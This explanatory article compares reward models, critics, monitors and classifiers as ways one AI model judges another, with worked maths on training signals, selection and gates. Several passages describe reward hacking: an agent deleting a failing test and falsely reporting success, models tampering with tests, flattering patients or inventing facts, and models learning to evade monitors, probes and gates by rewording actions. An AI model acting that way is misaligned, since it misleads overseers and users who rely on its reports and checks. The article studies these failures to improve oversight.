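# Reward models, critics, monitors and classifiers: four ways one AI model judges another

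## Why models are used to judge other models

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use some of their models to judge the work of others. Most of these are language models, programs that take in text and generate more of it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One model, the judged model, writes an answer, computer code or a plan of action. A second model, the judge, reads it and returns a verdict. Developers give judges four roles, which correspond roughly to four kinds of verdict: a reward model gives a score, a critic writes a criticism, a monitor raises an alert and a classifier assigns a label such as "allowed".

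Models are used to judge other models mainly because there are too few people to read everything that models write. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Alphabet, the interfaces through which software calls Google's own models handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. If a token is about three quarters of an English word and a person reads 250 words a minute, keeping up would take close to a hundred million people reading without a break. The figure includes text that customers send in, so the models' own output is smaller, but even a tenth of the total would be far more than people could read.

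AI laboratories now give much of their work to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI would need about three watchers for each researcher to have one person watching every running agent.

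Judging whether a model's output is correct is also harder than reading it. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to grade the comments of a model that reviews proposed code changes. The engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they hadn't written the code, according to Trębacz, who worked on the reviewer, in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Trębacz had the same trouble even with familiar code, and more than once dismissed a comment, then found after an hour of investigation that it was right.

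Models can be useful judges partly because finding a mistake often takes less computation than producing the work that contains it. A model may have to search widely to write a correct change to a program, but one well-aimed check can be enough to show that a change is wrong. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens a newer reviewer could use to look for them. The newer reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. However, the test could only count problems that people already knew about. Performance also dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code as the token limit fell, which is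 a drawback because model-written code most needs a reviewer that uses few tokens.

People are still involved, but judges select which cases they review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of internal monitoring, followed by human response. Developers also use more than one judge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage.

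### How training works

Some judges act while a model is still in training, and their part in it makes little sense without an outline of the process.

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine what text it generates. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text from books, websites and code. The model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and a fair amount of skill at reasoning. Pretraining does not make the model helpful, because a pretrained model continues a text in whatever way is likely, and may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

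Developers usually go on to train the model on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which nobody gives the model the right answer. The model attempts a task one or more times, and something outside it scores each attempt. Training then changes the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. For example, if a model solves a mathematics problem in three of eight attempts, the update makes it somewhat more likely to produce solutions like those three. Over many updates, the model can learn methods that no person demonstrated to it.

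During training, a short program can score answers to a mathematics problem with a known answer, and developers can run tests to score code. No such program exists for a letter of condolence or a summary of a lease. People can say which of two summaries they prefer, but they cannot do this for every attempt in a training run. So developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use it to score the rest. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. A reward model takes the environment's place, but its scores are learned from human preferences. Lambert calls it a "proxy objective", because training pushes towards a score that stands in for what people want.

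### What a judge can read

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. For a simple question, it may contain only the answer, but when an agent spends an afternoon repairing a program, it contains every file the agent opened, every command it ran, and the finished repair.

Most current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is often the most informative part of a trajectory, because a plan can appear there before the model carries it out. But the chain of thought is still text the model generates, and it may leave out some of what affected the answer.

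As a model processes each token, it computes internal numbers called activations. These differ for every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. A person looking at activations would see only long lists of numbers, but a small classifier called a probe can learn to detect patterns in them that go with, for example, a request for help with a crime.

How early a judge can give a verdict also depends on what it reads. In the talk on code review, Trębacz sorts oversight of a deployed agent by when it happens. Developers can check the chain of thought and the activations before the agent acts, check an action just before the agent takes it, and check the finished output before it becomes part of a larger system. Code review belongs to the last group, so the reviewer can examine a complete piece of work but can't prevent any harm the agent did while producing it.

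### Reward hacking

A scoring rule rarely captures exactly what its designers want, and reinforcement learning is good at finding ways to score well by exploiting flaws in the rule instead of doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking, and people do it too. If a call centre paid its staff by the number of calls they finished in an hour, some of them would soon learn to hang up on callers with complicated problems. They would finish more calls, but fewer customers would get help.

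Unlike the staff in this story, a model in training can cheat without knowing it. If an attempt that exploits a flaw in the scoring scores well, the update makes similar attempts more likely, whatever the designers intended. For instance, a model scored on passing tests may learn to write code that passes those tests and fails on everything else.

The effects can be milder than outright cheating and harder to notice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code-writing model trained too hard to maximise its reward may produce overly cautious or stylised work that frustrates the people who use it. Its score will have improved, so someone has to examine the work by other means to find the problem.

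### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that looks for bad cases can miss a bad case or flag a good one. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In an invented example, a judge examines 1,000 cases, 10 of them bad.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad cases | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good cases | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad (here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%). Recall is the share of bad cases that the judge catches (9 out of 10, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags (99 out of 990, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are right (9 out of 108, or about 8%).

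Many people find the last number surprising. The judge catches nine bad cases in ten and wrongly flags only one good case in ten, and yet eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. The cause is the base rate. Good cases outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the good ones is enough to swamp the bad. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

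If 500 of the 1,000 cases were bad, the same judge would catch 450 of them and wrongly flag 50 good ones, for a precision of 90%. A judge that does well on a test set where half the examples are bad can therefore produce mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic, where bad cases are rare. Accuracy is also misleading when bad cases are rare. The judge in the table is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right in 990.

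Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. People can estimate precision by checking only the flagged cases. To measure recall, they also need to find the bad cases that weren't flagged, which means reading through the material that was too much for them to read in the first place. Developers therefore tend to measure recall on faults they already know about or have planted, as in the code-review experiment, and the result may not carry over to kinds of faults that nobody has noticed yet.

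For a given judge, raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. Trębacz gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. If it is told to report every possible issue in a piece of code, recall is high but many of the reports are wrong. If it is told to report only serious bugs that the programmer would certainly fix, precision rises but some real bugs go unreported. A better judge can improve both, as GPT-5 did when OpenAI gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run programs.

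The right balance between missed mistakes and false alarms depends on who has to deal with them. Trębacz and colleagues wanted the code reviewer that programmers use every day to comment only when the damage a comment was likely to prevent outweighed the time needed to check it and the likely harm from a false alarm. They accepted some loss of recall because, they argue, people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. For the automated checks that score code during training, they tolerated over-sensitive verifiers, since the aim there is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no programmer has to read each false alarm. They advise against using one verifier for both jobs.

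### Where the four names come from

The names of the roles come from separate fields, which partly explains why they overlap so untidily.

The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning. Lambert recounts that researchers in that field had long used such models as substitutes for the reward an environment would give. The modern version arose from work on value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. It combined the older idea with preference learning, the study of how to infer what people value from the choices they make between alternatives.

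The term "critic", meaning a judge that explains what is wrong, comes from research on critiques written by models. The idea was that a list of suspected faults would help a person assess a long answer or a difficult program. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, is a well-known example. Trębacz and colleagues name it as an influence on their code reviewer, although they considered it unsuitable for practical deployment.

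The term "monitor" is older than language models. Software engineers have long used runtime monitoring, in which one program watches another as it runs and reports when it breaks a rule. In statistics and machine learning, a "classifier" is anything that sorts items into classes. The use of the term for models that allow or block text comes mostly from content moderation, where online platforms needed software to find spam and abuse because there were more posts than their staff could read.

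The word "critic" has a second meaning that causes confusion. In actor-critic reinforcement learning methods, the "actor" (also called the policy) is the model that chooses what to do, and the "critic" is a component that predicts how much more reward the actor will collect from its current position. Training compares this prediction with the reward that actually arrives to work out whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. This kind of critic forecasts reward and does not assess finished work or describe faults. A single training run for a language model can include both a reward model, which scores the completed answer, and an actor-critic critic, which predicts that score partway through the answer.

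## What makes a judge a reward model, critic, monitor or classifier

Five questions separate the four roles: what the judge reads, what it returns, who or what receives the verdict, whether the verdict comes in training or in deployment (when people are using the model), and what the verdict does. A verdict can change the judged model's weights, stop an action or only inform someone. The history of the four names helps little in telling the roles apart, and the general definition of a judge is too broad to separate them. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model acting as a judge may return a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale, which covers all four roles.

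A reward model's score goes to a training program, which changes the judged model's weights to raise the score. A critic's account of faults goes to a person or model that decides what to do about them. A monitor's alert goes to someone who can investigate it, and a classifier's label usually goes to software that can act on it immediately. The usual answers to the five questions are as follows.

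| Question | Reward model | Critic | Monitor | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the judge read? | A task and a finished attempt at it | A piece of work and the material around it | A trajectory, often with the chain of thought or activations | One input, output or proposed action, with some context |
| What does it return? | A score | A written account of faults | An alert | A label from a fixed set |
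| Who or what receives the verdict? | The training program | The person or model that will revise or approve the work | An investigator | Software that enforces a rule |
| When does the verdict come? | In training | Usually after the work, before anyone relies on it | Usually in deployment, during or after the work | Usually in deployment, before the output or action goes through |
| What does the verdict do? | Changes weights | Informs a revision or decision | Informs an investigation | Lets something through or stops it |

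Most of these answers have exceptions. For example, critics can also work in training, and some monitors read only a model's outputs. The verdict's receiver and effect separate the roles more reliably than its form does, because one form is easy to turn into another. Software that blocks everything above a risk score of 0.7 turns a score of 0.8 into the label "blocked". But a comment that a programmer can ignore has a different effect from a refusal that software enforces.

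### The deleted test

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) points out that a coding agent that can edit a program's tests may delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug that caused the failure. It cites a developer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

Suppose an online shop's pricing program has a test that enters the same discount code twice and checks that the price falls only once. The test fails, and a programmer tells an agent to fix it, meaning the pricing fault. After two failed repairs, the agent deletes the test and reports that all tests now pass. The remaining tests do pass, but customers can still use a code twice.

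If this happens in training, a reward model reads the task and the trajectory and returns a score of, say, 0.1 out of 1. The training program compares this score with the average for the agent's other attempts at the task, 0.5, and changes the agent's weights to make the deletion less likely. Nobody has to read the score. The deleted test doesn't need to be restored, because the agent was working on a practice copy of the program.

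Before the programmer accepts the proposed change, a critic reads it and returns a comment: "This removes the test for repeated discounts and doesn't fix the pricing fault. Restore the test, then check where the program records used codes." The programmer can send the agent back to work, fix the fault by hand, or ignore the comment and accept the change.

A monitor reads the whole trajectory, including a line in the chain of thought where the agent plans to delete the test because it can't make it pass. It returns the alert "possible test tampering, suspicion 8 out of 10", which goes into a queue. The next morning, when the shop may already be running the faulty code, an investigator opens the alert, checks whether the programmer had allowed the deletion, and looks for similar cases in other sessions.

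A classifier reads the programmer's request and the agent's delete command before the command runs. It returns "block", so the software that carries out the agent's commands refuses this one and the test stays in place. The agent's weights don't change, though, so it may try the same thing again.

All four judges in this story detected the deletion, but real ones often don't. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two Claude models prompted to act as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short, self-contained problems but only 42–65% on repairs to larger programs. In some of the misses, the monitor had accepted a plausible but wrong justification from the agent. How much a miss matters depends on the judge's role. A classifier that misses the deletion lets it through once, but a reward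 model gives the attempt a high score, which makes deletions more common.

### Why the role follows from the use

A judge's role depends on how developers use the judge, not on its weights or architecture (the way its parts fit together). The argument for this has three premises.

The same weights can do more than one job. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. They can also pick the best of up to 256 samples when the model is in use, without changing its weights. The same model can also be both the judge and the judged. OpenAI uses one underlying model to write code and to review it, with a different task each time, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

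Architecture does not settle the role either. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a reward model for coding agents in the form of a classifier. They trained a language model to read a trajectory and answer YES if the agent had solved the problem and NO if it had not. To get a reward, they took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers and calculated

score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO)).

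If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.75. A training program can use that score as a reward, but other software could use it to reject any code change that scores below 0.8. A general-purpose language model can also work as a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using Sonnet 4.6, with a suitable prompt, to approve or block a coding agent's actions.

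Finally, the same verdict from the same judge can have different effects depending on how it is used. In the shop example, imagine a judge that returns only the label "test deleted". A training program could subtract points for it, which would make the agent less likely to delete tests. An investigator could receive it by email, and the developers would learn about one deletion. Or software could use it to refuse the command, and the test would survive. People use the role names to mark these differences, so the names describe uses of a judge.

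Weights and architecture still limit which roles a judge can fill. A probe that returns a single number, for example, can't write a critique. But they don't determine which of the possible roles a judge has in a particular case, just as medical training doesn't determine whether a doctor examines a knee to plan an operation, settle an insurance claim or advise a football club on a transfer.

### Hard cases

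If a judge's role depends on how it is used, one language model can fill all four roles with four different prompts. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, with a scoring method that needs no further training of the language model. They used it to pick the best of several attempts at a task, track an agent's progress, and supply rewards. In a robotics test, the robot's model learned with only a little over half as many attempts as it needed with a reward for success alone.

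Filling several roles is not the same as filling them equally well. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges at picking the best finished answer and at choosing between partial answers step by step. They scored both jobs as

(judge's result − default result) ÷ (perfect judge's result − default result),

where the default is the answer the model gives without a judge's help. The best judge scored 0.177 at picking finished answers, ahead of 0.113 for the best specialised reward model. At choosing steps, the best judge managed only 0.138, against 0.195 for the best reward model made for that purpose. Zhou and colleagues also asked some of the judges for critiques, which the answering model used to revise its work. Every one of those judges did worse this way than simpler methods, by between 0.4% and 5.9%. The judges were fairly small models, and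 newer ones may write more useful critiques, but a good result in one job was clearly no guarantee of a good result in another.

Some judges change role but keep their name. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems where it could score well by tampering with the tests. In some runs, a monitor's flag lowered the reward for an attempt. The monitor was then working as a reward model, both in what received its verdict and in what the verdict did. This let the judged model learn from the monitor's mistakes, and it did. When the monitor was a language model, its accuracy fell by 43% over three runs because it missed more and more of the cheating. When the monitor was a probe, the judged model first cheated in ways the probe already missed, and later its activations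 shifted so that the probe missed still more.

In other runs, Wong and colleagues used the flags to drop attempts from the training data. A filter like this returns a label, as a classifier does, but it also stops the model from learning from an attempt that has already happened, which changes the model's final weights. This is selection, with the same receiver and timing as a reward model's verdict but no score to push up. When the probe was used as a filter, the judged model's activations no longer shifted to avoid it, although the model still cheated in the ways that the probe had missed from the start. For the language-model monitor, filtering was no better than a penalty.

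Flags can also determine which weights training updates. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an arithmetic game with three known ways to cheat, using a monitor that could detect only one of them. When a flag lowered the reward, the detectable kind of cheating disappeared, but about 26% of attempts contained a kind that the monitor always missed. Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and used the flags to decide which weights to update. They added two sets of new weights to the model, let flagged attempts change only one of the sets, and deleted that set after training. Cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. When they ignored the flags during training but still deleted the set, the model cheated in roughly 22% of attempts, so most of the improvement came from the flags. Developers therefore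 need to know both whether a verdict changes weights and how it changes them.

A judge that picks the best of several answers fits none of the four roles exactly. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that choose among a model's trajectories without updating the model from methods that use trajectories as training data. Picking the best answer is the first kind. Like a classifier, the judge determines what reaches the user, but it only compares the answers with each other. If an agent makes five attempts at the shop's problem and deletes the test in all of them, the judge still picks a winner, whereas a good classifier would block all five. If the developer later trains the model on the winning answers, the judge's choices also become a training signal.

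Many of the judges that make such choices have "reward model" in their name. Ke and colleagues distinguish outcome reward models, which assess the final result, from process reward models, which assess the reasoning that led to it. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used one process reward model both in training and in deployment. In training, it gives each complete trajectory a score s between 0 and 1, and the agent's reward is

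- (1 − γ)s if the agent's code fails the tests, and
- γ + (1 − γ)s if the code passes,

where γ is a constant between ½ and 1. With γ at 0.8, a well-run attempt that fails (s = 0.9) earns 0.18, and a messy one that passes (s = 0.1) earns 0.82. The judge can therefore reward good working habits without ever ranking a failure above a success.

When the trained agent is in use, it proposes several possible next actions, and the same judge scores each of them. The software multiplies each action's original probability by exp(β × score), where β sets how much the score counts. With β at 2, an action that scores 0.9 gains a factor of about 2.7 over one that scores 0.4. In the fastest setting, the software runs the action with the highest score. The weights stay fixed, so the judge is now used for selection, and Han and colleagues write that "the operational role changes". The judge also learned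 from complete trajectories but now has to assess unfinished ones. The judge in *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), also a process reward model, is further from the usual meaning of that name because it guides a coding agent's choice of actions without requiring full reinforcement learning.

A reviewer that blocks an action and explains why is both a classifier and a critic, because its verdict goes to both the software and the agent. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the software refuses to run it, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer at OpenAI. Such a reviewer would be only a classifier if it blocked actions without explaining why, and only a critic if it gave advice that the agent could ignore.

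The Anthropic classifier can block at one stage of a job and only warn at a later one. When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the classifier checks the instructions and can block them. When the results come back, it checks the second agent's actions, but if it finds a problem it only attaches a warning for the first agent to read.

### Do the labels still mean anything?

Even if a role depends only on use, the four names still matter, because a judge can be good enough for one use and useless for another. A developer can't build one good judge and assume it will work wherever they need a verdict.

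Shum and colleagues compared two early judges for coding agents that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. One raised the share of problems solved by 4.7 percentage points and the other by 4.5. But when the judges were used to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, one produced steady improvement while the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

The two judges differed in scores that hardly matter when picking a winner. A judge can pick well just by putting a correct attempt at the top, but in training every score affects the weights, including those of mediocre and failed attempts. The judge that worked in training was better at scoring successes above failures across the whole range. Its scores were also about three times better calibrated. (If a judge is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the attempts it scores at 0.9 are correct.) Shum and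 colleagues attribute the difference in training results to these two properties. They compared only two judges, so the experiment can't show how much each property contributed, but it shows that success in one role is weak evidence of success in another.

Roles also differ in what a mistake costs, which is partly why Trębacz and colleagues advise against using one verifier for both training and code review. The costs determine how suspicious a judge should be before it raises a flag. Suppose that a judge puts the probability that a case is bad at p. Flagging the case is cheaper on average if

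p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,

which is the same as

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the judge should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If the two are equally harmful, it should flag only what has more than a 50% chance. A false alarm from a reward model lowers the score of one honest attempt among thousands, while one from a critic wastes a programmer's time and one from a classifier interrupts somebody's work.

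Anthropic's classifier shows how much the balance between false positives and misses can shift without any change to the weights. Its two stages use the same model and the same prompt apart from the final instruction. The first stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage, instructed to reason carefully, reconsiders only the flagged actions, which cut the false positive rate to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% in a test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

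The role also affects what a judge should read. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier sees the transcript, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous. Removing those messages would deprive a monitor that looks for bad intentions of some of its best evidence. Judges used in training can read extra information about the task that isn't available when a programmer only half explains a problem. Timing also imposes limits. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) contrasts judges that need a completed response with probes that can raise a warning while the model is still generating one.

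A judge's training data also depends on its role. According to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn to sort text into 6 to 14 kinds of harm. A short list suits software that needs a quick, predictable label. Other judges take their criteria in ordinary language each time they run, which is more useful when every task has its own requirements. Shum and colleagues trained their reward model for coding agents on whole trajectories, using tests to identify which attempts had worked, and generally got the best results with two successes for every failure.

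A judge's past use also matters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular when one judge supplies the training reward and a judge from the same family grades the finished model. The grade may be high because the model has learned what that kind of judge rewards. A developer who doesn't track which judge did which job could easily mistake such a grade for independent evidence.

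### One word for several roles

Published work uses the four names inconsistently, and a judge's name often reflects its history more than what it does. For example, CriticGPT writes comments about faults, but the OpenHands Critic, which Shum and colleagues list among their predecessors, returns a score. Zhou and colleagues tested two judges named Skywork-Critic on picking answers but could not use them in the part of their study that required written critiques.

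"Monitor" covers an even wider range of judges. Wong and colleagues use it for judges that lower a reward or remove training data. Trębacz and colleagues call OpenAI's code reviewer an "output monitor", although it writes comments for programmers and is a critic by the five questions. The OpenAI article on reviewing agent actions uses "model-based monitors" for judges that can block actions. Anthropic calls its own blocking judge both a "transcript classifier" and a "transcript monitor".

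Some researchers avoid the problem by calling the judge a "verifier", but this usually leaves its role unclear. Shum and colleagues use "reward model" and "execution-free verifier" interchangeably for a judge that assesses code without running it, whether it is used to train an agent or only to choose among the agent's attempts. Kwok and colleagues call a judge a verifier whether it chooses an answer, tracks an agent's progress or supplies a reward.

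## How a verdict acts: training signal, selection or gate

A verdict can serve as a training signal that changes the judged model's weights, as a way to choose among finished outputs, or as a gate that allows or blocks a single output or action. The difference matters most when the judge is wrong. If a kind of bad answer fools the judge once in a thousand attempts, it will usually stay about that rare when the verdict is used only as a gate, but training on the verdict can make it the model's normal behaviour.

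### The gradient signal

Reinforcement learning changes the weights after the judge has scored a group of attempts at the same task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the basic update as

Δθ = η × (1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here θ are the weights, x is the task, and y₁ to y_G are the G attempts. π(yᵢ | x) is the model's probability of producing attempt yᵢ, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The learning rate η is a small number that scales every step. The judge affects only Aᵢ, the advantage. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage's size. This is a policy-gradient update, where the policy is the judged model.

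Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models, calculates the advantage by comparing each attempt with the others at the same task:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Practical versions also limit how far one update can change the model, and many add a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

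Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would have got an advantage of 1, so the lone success gets a push more than two and a half times as large for the same reward. In general, with k successes among G attempts, each success gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)).

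| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total push towards successes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures | 0 |

The last column is the number of successes times the advantage of each, divided by eight. It shows that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts doesn't dominate training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update for a group with k successes in G attempts is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the attempts succeed. But with one success, all of the push goes to a single attempt. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that such updates are noisy, because there are no other successes to average out that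 attempt's accidental features. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the group produces no push. The first paper estimates that this happens in 44% of groups of eight in the training logs it analyses.

According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), GRPO mostly reinforces successes while the model usually fails, and mostly penalises failures once it usually succeeds. Reinforcing rare successes strongly helps if they come from good reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same reinforcement, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will get about four of sixteen attempts right. If only one is right, which is worse than guessing, that attempt still gets an advantage of 3.87. When Wang and colleagues instead reinforced every success by the same fixed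 amount, a small model's average score on eight mathematics tests rose from 34.2 to 36.6, although its score on MATH-500, where answers are harder to guess, fell from 56.6 to 53.6.

Training reinforces an attempt that the judge passes by mistake as strongly as one that is right by luck. If all eight attempts are bad, the group should produce no update, but if the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. The model then makes similar attempts more often, and the fault spreads if the judge passes those too. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, however, training doesn't introduce a kind of answer that the model never produces, however well it would score.

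### Selection

A judge that picks the best of n attempts also favours whatever it scores too highly, but it can make an answer at most n times as likely as in a single attempt (16 times for the best of 16). An attempt's rank u is the share of the model's attempts, from 0 to 1, that the judge would score lower. For a single random attempt, every value of u is equally likely, so the probability density is 1. The best of n attempts has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than n.

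The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each chosen answer, and averages this over the chosen answers. For the density above, the average comes to

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Since e to the power 1.84 is about 6.3, a typical chosen answer has become roughly six times as likely. Choosing between two attempts gives 0.19 nats, and choosing among 256, as in the probe work in *Features as Rewards*, gives 4.55. The formula assumes that the judge never gives two attempts the same score, and ties make the divergence lower.

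Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a flaw that the judge always mistakes for excellence. With best-of-16, a flawed answer wins whenever at least one of the sixteen has the flaw. This happens about 1.6% of the time, so 98.4% of users still get an answer without it. Best-of-16 can multiply the flaw's probability by at most 16. Training on the same judge has no such limit, because each update changes the model that makes the next attempts. Selection also loses this limit if a developer trains the model on the winning answers and repeats the process. Two rounds of best-of-16 can multiply the original probability by up to 16 × 16, or 256.

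Developers also choose between whole models, where there are fewer candidates but each choice matters more. Ward and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic game with three ways to cheat, only one of which their monitor could detect. To find which model a developer unaware of the other two would have picked, they ranked the models by reward minus twice the rate of detectable cheating. Excluding models trained with their own method, the top-ranked model had been penalised for detectable cheating during training, and it cheated in 28% of attempts. The cheating that the monitor missed had already influenced this model's training, and using the same monitor to choose a model could not reveal it.

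### What a gate changes

A gate doesn't change the model's weights, so a mistake by the judge affects only the case it is judging. How much of an advantage this is over a training signal depends on what happens after a refusal.

Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposed actions is harmful, and a gate catches 90% of these and never blocks a harmless one. Without retries, 1% of the proposals are harmful actions that get through. If the agent starts afresh after each refusal until a proposal passes, only slightly more, 1.1%, of the actions it carries out are harmful. But an agent may instead keep proposing the same harmful action in different versions. If the gate's misses are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of ten such proposals gets through is 65%. Retrying then makes the gate a form of selection, because the version that gets carried out is one the gate fails to catch.

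In practice, a gate's misses are rarely independent. It may always block one wording of a command and always miss another, so an agent that fails ten times with the same wording might get through if it varied the wording. If the gate explains its refusals, as OpenAI's reviewer of agent actions does, the agent can find a version that passes in fewer attempts. This is useful when the agent is looking for a safer way to do its job, but it could also guide an agent towards a harmful version that the gate would miss.

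Developers can also use a gate's verdicts to change a model's weights. If the gate in the earlier example of the shop blocks dozens of test deletions a week, the agent's developers might adjust its training and release new versions until that number falls. They would then be optimising against the gate, slowly and by hand. The number could fall because the agent deletes fewer tests, or because it deletes them in ways the gate doesn't catch.

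A more direct route is to train a new model on the transcripts that the gate let through, including those it should have blocked. Even a few of these may matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, describes an experiment in which six models learned from another model's transcripts before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the transcripts contained cheating, but two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the transcripts, two of eight models still learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off instead. With so few models, the experiment shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

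### Three ways to use a monitor in training

In training, a developer can make a verdict count for more or less. Wong and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far of the ways to do this. Their 670 training runs included the coding runs described earlier, in which a model learned to get past its monitors. The judged model was always Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, answering without a chain of thought. They trained it with GRPO, on 16 attempts at each task, in three environments with a known loophole.

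| Environment | What earned reward | How the model hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Tampering with the tests |
| Questions from patients | 1.0 for agreeing with a doctor's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistaken guess | Telling patients that their guess was right |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counting double | Inventing facts |

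The model found these loopholes unprompted. In the biographies, for example, its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, while the share of its claims supported by a reference text fell from 23% to 11%. Wong and colleagues ran each setting with ten seeds (random orders of the training tasks) because hacking can occur in one run and not in another.

The monitors were probes and language models. Wong and colleagues trained the main probes on examples of bad behaviour from other settings, such as deception, so that the probes would not be tailored to the loophole. The usual language-model monitor was a much larger Qwen model, which was given only a general description of reward hacking and scored each attempt's suspiciousness from 0 to 10. A monitor's score affected training in one of three ways. A proportional penalty grew with the score, and a thresholded penalty took a fixed amount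 off the reward of any attempt above a cut-off. The third method dropped attempts above the cut-off, so they affected neither the comparison within their group nor the policy-gradient update.

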